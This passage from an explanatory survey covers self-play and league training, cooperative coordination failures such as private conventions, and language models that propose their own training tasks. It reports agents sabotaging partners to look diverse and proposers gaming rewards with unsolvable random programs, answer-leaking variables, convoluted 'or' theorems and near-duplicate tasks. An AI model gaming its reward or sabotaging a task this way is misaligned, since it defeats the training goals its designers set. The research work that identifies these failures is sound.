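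Another possibility is that the agents never settled. Their even win rate doesn't rule this out, because the circling rock-paper-scissors learner produces one too. Freezing Green and training a new Pink against it would test this directly. If the new Pink earned more reward than the old one, the pair was not in equilibrium even under the rewards used in training.

### Training against older copies

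The easiest remedy is to save old versions of the agent and use them as opponents. Bansal and colleagues tested how far back to go with their simulated sumo wrestlers. At round $v$ of training, they drew the opponent at random from the versions between round $\delta v$ and round $v$. With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an agent at round 4,000 meets opponents from rounds 2,000 to 4,000.

They trained one agent for each of four values of $\delta$ and had the four play one another at many points in training. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three; the remaining games were draws.

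| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of versions ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions ($\delta = 0$) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version produced the fewest wins with both bodies, but the best choice depended on the body. The humanoid that practised against all versions lost as often as the one that practised only against the latest. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a useful opponent, while a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing.

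Keeping old copies as opponents takes little more than storage, but they all come from the same run and may play in similar ways. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, policies did well against their usual type of opponent and badly against agents from other runs. They therefore also trained policies in pools of three, where each policy played against randomly chosen past and present members of the pool. They compared the best of the three with the best of three policies trained separately, so both sides had three attempts. The pool did significantly better with humanoids and about the same with ants, perhaps because separate ant runs produce similar behaviour.

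### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

A random selection of old opponents may contain few that can still beat the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of StarCraft II, used a league in which some agents existed only to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes three types of agent.

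- **Main agents** are the ones meant for use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% are for old main agents that they can no longer beat and for past exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** train against the main agents alone. Once they win more than 70% of their games, or run out of time, the program adds a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter to its starting point.
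- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat the whole league. They are sometimes reset too.

Main agents meet past players according to how hard they are to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, the opponent's weight in the draw is

$$(1-x)^p$$

where $p$ sets how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. With $p = 2$, opponents that the agent beats 95%, 70% and 30% of the time would get about 0.4%, 15% and 84% of the games. An opponent it always beats gets none.

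Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in smaller runs with one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races. Self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1519. Mixing in difficult past opponents raised the rating only to 1540, but it raised the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, from 46% to 71%, so most of the forgetting had not shown up in the rating. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and league exploiters raised it to 1824.

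The full AlphaStar system reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players. It began by imitating human games, which by the spinning-top argument lets training start above the widest part of the top. Vinyals and colleagues point out that because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, its ranking does not measure how well someone could exploit it over repeated games.

AlphaStar's league took a lot of computing power. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips each, or about 17,000 chip-days in total, and each agent had 16,000 matches running at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which tried to follow the same arrangement with less hardware, generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gives the exploiters specific goals and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did.

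### Calculating which opponents to train against

A league depends on many hand-chosen percentages. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more systematic scheme called policy-space response oracles.

1. Play all the saved policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a probability for each saved policy.
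3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Save the new policy and return to step 1.

Several methods differ only in step 2. Putting all the probability on the newest policy produces the learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Giving every policy equal probability produces fictitious play, an old method from game theory. Calculating a Nash equilibrium of the table produces the method that escaped the cycle in the first section.

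In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if step 3 finds exact best responses, though in the worst case it must first add every strategy in the game. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and each can take a long time to train. The table also grows quickly with the number of players. With 10 policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five.

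Lanctot and colleagues therefore also built a version that needs fewer computing resources. It trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and needs no table. In a laser-tag game, agents that had learned together lost between 34% and 72% of their combined reward when paired with agents from other runs, depending on the map. With the new method, the loss was between 5.5% and 15%.

In experiments with Leduc poker, which uses only six cards, a form of fictitious play ended with lower exploitability than the response-oracle agents, but those agents won more against a set of fixed opponents.

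Researchers are still working on the scheme. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play it requires, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the policies as programs.

### Adding weak opponents on purpose

A strong league may contain no weak players, so an agent trained in it never learns to exploit bad play. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a pool of strong league players, older copies of itself and hand-written weak players. One of the weak players, the "maniac", raises 95% of the time, and another nearly always folds.

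In Leduc poker, the agent won an average of about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the weak players over eight runs. An agent trained only in the league won about 0.5. The advantage was similar against weak players that Murgoci and colleagues had kept out of training. The agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

In addition to the pool, the agent needed a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, which its network reads so that it can work out whom it is facing. An agent without such a record has to use the same policy against a maniac as against an expert. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record from the trained agent, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 against familiar weak players and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new ones.

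Each Leduc run took 12 hours on one graphics processor, a tiny fraction of the computation AlphaStar used, though Leduc is a far smaller game. The test was also fairly easy, because the new weak players resembled the styles used in training and none learned during play. Writing suitable weak players by hand would be harder in a game as large as full poker.

### Opponents as part of the objective

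All these methods change which opponents the agent meets and how often. Training maximises the agent's average reward over opponents drawn from a collection $D$, so changing $D$ changes what training maximises, even if the reward function stays the same.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains nine players who always throw rock and one who always throws scissors. An agent that meets all ten equally often scores best by always throwing paper. It averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per game but loses every game to the scissors player.

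If the designers care about the agent's worst result instead, it should throw rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. It then averages 1/3 of a point against every player in the pool. So even with the same reward and the same pool, the best agent depends on whether the designers want the most wins in total or want no opponent to come out ahead. AlphaStar's weighting leans towards the second aim. Vinyals and colleagues chose it because an agent that maximises its average can ignore a rare opponent that always beats it.

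Even the second agent can lose to opponents outside the pool. It loses an average of 2/3 of a point per game against a newcomer who always throws paper. Weighting can only protect an agent against strategies that some member of the pool plays.

The choice of opponents also makes a large difference in a commercial game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, trained four leagues in the sword-fighting game For Honor. All the main agents had the same reward, 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss. Only the exploiters' rewards differed:

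- The standard exploiters had the same reward as the main agents.
- The aggressive exploiters also earned points for hitting the opponent.
- The defensive exploiters also lost points when they were hit.
- The "minimax" exploiters also received a reward for putting the main agent in positions that its own network rated as bad.

After equal training time, the main agent trained with minimax exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the standard league. It won 70% against the one trained with defensive exploiters and 66% against the one trained with aggressive exploiters. The main agent trained with aggressive exploiters beat the one trained with defensive exploiters in 79% of duels. A bonus for landing hits therefore affected a main agent that never received it, by changing the opponents it trained against.

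These figures compare only the best of three runs from each league. The minimax exploiters also learned faster than the others, so the main agent in their league met more finished opponents in the same time. The difference may come as much from the number of opponents as from how they played.

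## What goes wrong when the agents are rewarded for succeeding together?

When agents share a reward, each earns more by working around its partner's weaknesses, whereas an opponent in a competitive game earns more by attacking them. Suppose a robot cook can only pick up plates from the left-hand counter. A partner that learns alongside it will put all the plates there, and the team's score won't reveal the limitation.

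Agents rewarded for succeeding together can develop arbitrary signals. When one network controls both players, it can give a gesture any meaning, as long as it interprets the gesture the same way when playing the other role. All such codes earn the same reward, so chance events early in training decide which one the agents use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. A new partner can't work out such a convention from the rules of the game.

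### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem to a single choice in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 with its copy. A separately trained agent also settles on one of the nine, but nothing in the game makes any one of them the obvious choice. The two agents match one time in nine, so their average score is about 0.11.

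The tenth lever is the only one that the rules set apart, so two players who both look for a lever a stranger could identify will pull it and score 0.9. This works only if the partner reasons the same way, since a self-play agent never pulls that lever. Even if the tenth lever paid 0.2, it would be the better choice for two strangers, because they would average only 1/9 by guessing among the other nine.

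With Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, agents learn through ordinary training to choose the lever with a reward of 0.9. In every training game, the program shuffles the names of the interchangeable levers separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then matches its copy only one time in nine, so the 0.9 lever becomes the best choice.

### Why a perfect score is not enough

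As noted earlier, all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average payoff. This remains true when the two players have learned different equilibria. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) gives a short proof. Let $f(x,y)$ be the first player's average payoff, which the second player tries to keep low, and let $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ be two equilibria. Then

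$$f(x_1,y_1)\ \ge\ f(x_2,y_1)\ \ge\ f(x_2,y_2)\ \ge\ f(x_1,y_2)\ \ge\ f(x_1,y_1)$$

The first and third steps hold because the first player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium, and the other two hold because the second player can't. The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal.

The lever game lacks this property. It is an equilibrium for both players to pull lever 1, and another for both to pull lever 2, but a player from one pair scores 0 with a player from the other. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, make the same point with a two-action game. They also prove that in games with more than two players, a strategy learned through self-play keeps some protection against players it did not train with if the game is close to a set of separate two-player zero-sum games and the game's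 equilibria are close to equilibria of each one. Their experiments suggest that multiplayer poker is close enough to such a set among the strategies that self-play reaches.

The agents in the previous section that lost to strangers had not reached an equilibrium of the game they were meant to win, so better training could in principle have helped. But the self-play agent in the lever game already has the highest possible score, so more training on the same objective cannot improve it.

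A partner's mistakes also do an agent more harm than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a payoff of 3 gets 7 when its opponent blunders, while in the cooperative game, an agent that plans for 8 gets 1 when its partner blunders.

### Private codes in Hanabi

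Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and the game ends after three mistakes. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, players give them extra meanings.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had every pair play 10,000 games. All the methods build on SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time.

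| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are almost identical, although the first method's agents could hardly play with one another. In one pairing of SAD agents, one player gave a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable, helped by tying play to the actual cards.

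Other-play shuffles the colours, so a code that depends on one particular colour stops working. Agents can still develop codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. They could not follow the self-play agent even though it was a favourable choice for its kind, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed.

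### Rigid cooks in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues had run a larger test with people a year earlier, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The designers also gave bonuses for steps such as filling the pot, but faded them to zero during training, so leftover bonuses don't explain what followed.

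The researchers compared three kinds of agent. Two had trained only with other agents, one by self-play and the other in a population, and the third had trained with a model of human play. They built the model from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. Each of 60 participants then played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored clearly higher in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two kinds in the remaining kitchens. Their overall advantage was statistically significant, though the paper shows the average scores only in a bar chart.

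In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the upper of two pots. They waited for a person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated human, probably because people learned the agents' habits and adjusted.

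*PopGen* (2026) shows that such an agent may learn only part of the job. In a cooking game, a self-play agent whose partner filled the pot but never started it fetched plates about 22 times per game, never started the pot itself, and served nothing. With partners that only plated and served, it never brought an onion.

### How far has the gap closed?

In Hanabi, the gap between how well agents play with their training partners and with agents from separate runs of the same method has nearly closed. Many learning algorithms include a bonus for keeping choices random, and Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made it much larger than usual. Consider a game with three actions. The first two give a reward of 2 if both players choose the same one and −2 if one player chooses the first and the other the second.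 The third gives 1 whenever either player chooses it. Separate self-play runs settle on the first or the second action, and agents from different runs average 0 when paired. With a strong enough bonus, a slight early preference for the first action loses more of the randomness bonus than it gains in reward from the game, so the preference disappears.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every run reaches the same policy if the bonus is large enough, at least when the policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. But in Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree also made the agents play extremely badly.

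Other-play does better there, and its results don't seem to depend on who writes the code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Yokai with 22 versions of other-play and kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently. Those agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

Recent Hanabi results show that agreement among agents does not guarantee agreement with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write game-playing programs and compared these with trained networks. The outside partners were human-like bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), trained on more than 100,000 human games, and a rule-based bot that follows a player community's written conventions.

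| Agent | With itself | With another run | With human-like bots | With the rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

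The randomness bonus made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better with human-like partners than agents from ordinary self-play. They had all learned the same way to play, which differed from the way humans play. The network in the last row trained by self-play with an extra reward for choosing the moves a convention-following program would choose. These scores count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, whereas Hu and colleagues let their human teams keep their points, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

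The written programs did well in a harder version of Overcooked. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play scored 194 with itself and −30 with other runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 with themselves and 218 with other runs. The models had at most two hours to write and test each program. They could test it only in games between copies, but were told to make it work with independently written partners. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest score with a copy, the programs again did worse with independently written partners than with copies, and the gap was larger for the more capable models. Greater ability therefore does not remove private conventions if the objective still rewards them.

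The models have also read much of the same text, which may help them make the same choices, as a common culture helps people. Memorised solutions probably don't explain their success, because GPT-6 Astra beat every earlier method in all six kitchens even though it could not name any of them. But Chirra and colleagues did not test any real people.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 73 participants in two of the original kitchens. They trained several self-play agents across many generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. With people, the new agent had the highest average score of the six methods, although most of the others had trained in those two kitchens and it had not. Varied kitchens alone were not enough. In a simpler foraging game, self-play agents trained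 on many layouts still formed conventions, and with new partners on new layouts they scored about half as much as the new method.

### Agents that ruin the task on purpose

To get varied training partners, Sarkar and colleagues considered rewarding each new pair of agents for scoring well together and badly with earlier pairs. This should produce different strategies, but agents can score badly with earlier pairs more easily by not cooperating with them than by learning a different strategy.

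In Overcooked, for example, a cook can begin by putting a plate in an odd place. If its partner picks the plate up, the cook treats it as its usual partner and works normally. Otherwise, the cook spoils the game. As a result, two pairs that cook in exactly the same way can still look incompatible. In Hanabi, agents with similar incentives deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early.

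An adversary rewarded for a team's failure does the same. In a zero-sum game, the learner learns to defend itself against an adversary's attacks, but in a cooperative cooking game, a player whose partner refuses to cook can learn nothing useful.

Sarkar and colleagues tried to prevent such recognition signals by starting games from positions that a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners had reached, then switching to the familiar partner without notice. As a result, an agent could not reliably tell when sabotage would increase its reward. People scored higher with an agent trained with the resulting partners than with a self-play agent.

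*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) showed that sabotage does not require recognition. In this game, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two good pairs are A with C and B with E. Each scores 1, and swapping partners gives 0. Suppose the first pair replaces C with D. It loses 0.1 with its own partner, but a stranger who plays B now gets −1 instead of 0. If the pair earns a quarter of a point for each point a stranger loses, the weight used in Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, the change gains it 0.25 and loses it 0.1, even though D is worse than C whatever the partner does. The players also have no signal to hide, because there is only one move.

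The remedy is to allow only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. D fails this test and C passes. To enforce this, rational policy gradient gives each agent a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator receives the reward for diversity or for exposing a weakness, and it can increase that reward only by changing how it plays, which changes what the agent learns. To do this, it calculates how its behaviour will affect the agent's next learning steps. After training, the designers discard the manipulators.

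In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, agents rewarded directly for diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. Agents trained with Sarkar and colleagues' method scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others. Both groups blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 with their own partners and with others, so sabotage accounted for almost all of the apparent diversity in this kitchen.

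The method can also search for honest partners that expose a weakness. One self-play agent that scored 240 with itself averaged 4.6 with such a partner, or about one soup every four games. The agent expected both cooks to move clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible. Self-play had produced an agent that could not adapt, even though the kitchen doesn't force cooks into incompatible strategies.

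In a kitchen where the cooks must pass ingredients to each other, agents trained for diversity with the new method worked almost perfectly with every partner in the test, including those trained by other methods. In two more complicated kitchens, they worked much better with partners from separate runs than self-play agents did, but did not close the gap completely. Training took roughly six times as long as self-play, and Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that it always produces policies that pass their test.

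## Do language models that set their own tasks fail in the same way?

In the cases so far, people designed the game and the agents only learned to play it. Some language models now also write their own training tasks. The same model acts as both the proposer, which sets problems, and the solver, which attempts them. Since the proposer decides what the solver practises, a badly chosen reward for the proposer can ruin the training even if the solver's reward is correct.

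### One model in two roles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in this way on short Python programs. The only human-written task they gave it was one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. A round of training has five steps.

1. The proposer looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input.
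2. Python runs the program twice. The training software rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver sees part of the task and supplies the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. The learning algorithm updates the network, which serves both roles, using both rewards.

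The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the software has the solver attempt each task several times and works out the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver always or never solves therefore earns nothing. There are also small penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses.

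The method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written tasks. But most of the benefit did not depend on rewarding the proposer. Training both roles raised a related model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4.

### What a proposer can earn from a useless task

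Zhao and colleagues wanted to reward tasks of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the most to a task that the solver almost never solves. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability $p$. The proposer's average reward is then

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The second term accounts for the cases in which all eight attempts fail and the proposer gets nothing. The reward is highest, at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. It falls to about 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and to 0.10 at $p = 0.9$.

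Several kinds of task have a success rate near one in four. One is a good problem slightly beyond the solver's ability. Another is a long, tangled program in which every step is easy but the solver has many chances to make a mistake. A third is a program that prints one of four words at random, so the solver can only guess. The proposer gets a reward of 0.65 for each of them.

As the solver masters the good problem, the reward for it falls towards 0. The solver can't master the random program, so the reward for that program stays at 0.65 as long as the solver varies its guesses. The reward was meant to keep tasks at the edge of the solver's ability, but it also favours tasks that the solver can never learn.

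Running each program twice removes many of these tasks, but not all. A program that picks one of four words at random gives the same word twice a quarter of the time. Five runs would let through only about 0.4% of such programs, but Zhao and colleagues used two to save computing time.

Repeated runs would not catch a task that is contrived but repeatable. In one variant of the method, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, which should have made tasks steadily harder. It often wrote a program that just called an old one and returned the result. Other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. Performance fell when Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, so they left them in. The drop may have occurred because the software was changing tasks after the proposer had written them.

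### Training with and without a filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Survive or Collapse* whether the filter or the reward does more to keep this kind of training stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python function will print. The other uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

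The filter lets a Python program into the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, any proposal that the software can read enters the pool.

The solver's reward came in two versions. One compared the answer with the program's output. The other rewarded agreement among 16 attempts at the same task, without using the true output. If $k$ attempts gave the same answer, each earned $k/16$. For example, if ten attempts answered 7 and six answered 8, each 7 earned 0.625 and each 8 earned 0.375, whichever was right.

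The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate. In one version, the software measured the solve rate against the program's real output. In the other, it used the output the proposer had claimed when it wrote the task. The table gives the final accuracy for the seven combinations Pu and colleagues ran. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 in the small language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Coding | Small language |
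|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | real output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | claimed output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | claimed output | real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | claimed output | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the coding task, every model with the filter improved greatly, including one whose rewards never used a correct answer, while all the models without it ended up far worse than before training.

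The agreement reward fails because, as in the lever game, it rewards matching, so 16 identical answers earn full marks even if they are wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and accuracy. Without the filter, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 training steps, which means that the attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. With the filter, the gap stayed near zero, even though both rewards were still based on the model's own answers. When a task has one right answer, separate attempts probably agree on it more often than on any particular mistake, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers.

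With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, coding performance surprisingly collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues suggest that using real outputs led the proposer to write cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts converged faster. Both models still ended below 0.01, so the choice affected only the speed of the collapse. In the small language, using real outputs did less damage, with a final accuracy of 0.38 compared with 0.18 for claimed outputs.

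### How much can leak through?

Pu and colleagues also tried a leaky filter, which admits a fixed share of the programs that fail the check. They used the model whose rewards depend only on claimed outputs and agreement. A 5% leak raised the training gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44 but hardly changed coding accuracy, which fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Coding accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but it was 0.004 with a 40% leak.

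This collapse did not show in the average over a broader set of tests, which covered several kinds of problem, until the leak was large. At a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak. The gap in training had already widened at a 5% leak.

Pu and colleagues tested whether a leak is safer once the model has settled by training with a strict filter for 150 steps and then letting 5% through. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the model that kept the strict filter. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Either a late leak is worse than an early one, or runs vary so much that small differences between them mean little.

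### Is the filter more important than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The second conclusion holds less well in their small-language experiments, where solvers graded against real outputs scored 0.50 and 0.58 without the filter. With 150 test problems, chance can easily shift a score by 0.04, so neither result is clearly different from the starting 0.53. These models learned little but did not collapse, and the filtered models scored only somewhat higher, at 0.60 to 0.63.

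The likely reason is that the small language can't produce an ambiguous task, whereas Python can. A Python program's output may depend on the order in which Python stores a set, on how it displays a decimal number, or on side effects. Grading against one run's output then penalises answers that would be correct on another run. Changing the grading method can't fix this, because the question has no single answer. Pu and colleagues accept this point and describe the small language as having a built-in filter.

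A reward could also serve as the filter. The learning algorithm compares the 16 attempts at a task with one another, so if the reward gave 0 to every attempt at an unrepeatable task, none would rank above the others and the solver would learn almost nothing from that task. Pu and colleagues did not test such a reward. Either way, the practical lesson is to check that a task has a definite answer before giving any reward for it.

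A filter also doesn't make tasks useful. Fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training with the strict filter. The model trained with real outputs for both rewards learned quickly for about 160 steps, then learned more slowly by repeating old tasks, and stopped improving after about step 440.

### Theorems full of "or"

In formal mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof, so ambiguous answers are not a problem, but proposers can still write useless tasks. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one for practice. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeded or the theorem was among the easiest 30%.

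After about 4 million attempted proofs, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original set, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such a theorem is true if any one alternative is, so it can be provable but still difficult for the solver. This presumably explains why these theorems earned a high reward.

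Bailey and colleagues responded by adding a third role, the guide, which is another copy of the model. It scores each new theorem for its clarity and its relevance to the unsolved one. The proposer's reward is the solve-rate reward multiplied by this score, so an irrelevant or convoluted theorem gets little reward no matter how hard it is. With the guide, the share of "or" theorems stayed close to that of the original set.

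The guide affected the solver less than the change in the theorems might suggest. Bailey and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the original theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this one, at 1.6 points, is only slightly larger. The version without the guide produced far more theorems that the solver could train on, but the extra theorems did not help the solver.

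Tying each new theorem to an unsolved one mattered more. A proposer without these targets or the guide wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but its solver did no better than one trained on the original theorems alone. A proposer that had the targets but stayed fixed during training gave better results, though its theorems soon became too easy for the solver.

With the full method, the small model proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. But the small model had trained on these theorems and had by then made 6.3 million attempts, including those at practice theorems. The comparison therefore shows how far long practice can take a small model rather than which model is better at mathematics.

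The guide protects only against flaws that people have already noticed. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the theorems proposed during a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. The guide also does not learn, and they expect that the hardest problems will require one that does.

They also found that, with one common learning algorithm, the solver soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt, so most solve rates were 0 or 1. The proposer gets no reward at either rate, so it stopped learning.

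### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

The solve rate says how hard a task is, but not whether practising it helps. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces it with an estimate of the task's effect on the solver. Training on any task pushes the network's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. The method compares this direction, $g$, with $g_{\text{ref}}$, the direction in which a set of reference problems would push them:

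$$r = \cos(g,\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A task is eligible only if the solver solves it in some but not all attempts.

One test copied the set-up of Zhao and colleagues but used the new reward, with 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw as the reference set. Over three runs each, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The mathematics results varied by almost 3 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. The new reward also takes more computing, and after equal computing time its advantage was less than 1 point in both subjects.

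In the same experiment, a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% on mathematics, slightly more than the average with a proposer trained on the solve-rate reward, which rewards difficulty. On coding it scored 55.0%, about 2 points below the average with that reward. Together with the small benefit that Zhao and colleagues measured, this suggests that rewarding difficulty adds little.

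The new reward could be exploited too. In a second experiment, on the same 3,323 theorems that Bailey and colleagues used, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and its proof served as the reference. The surest way to push the solver in the same direction as that proof is to set the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem the proposer had been shown, often with only the names changed.

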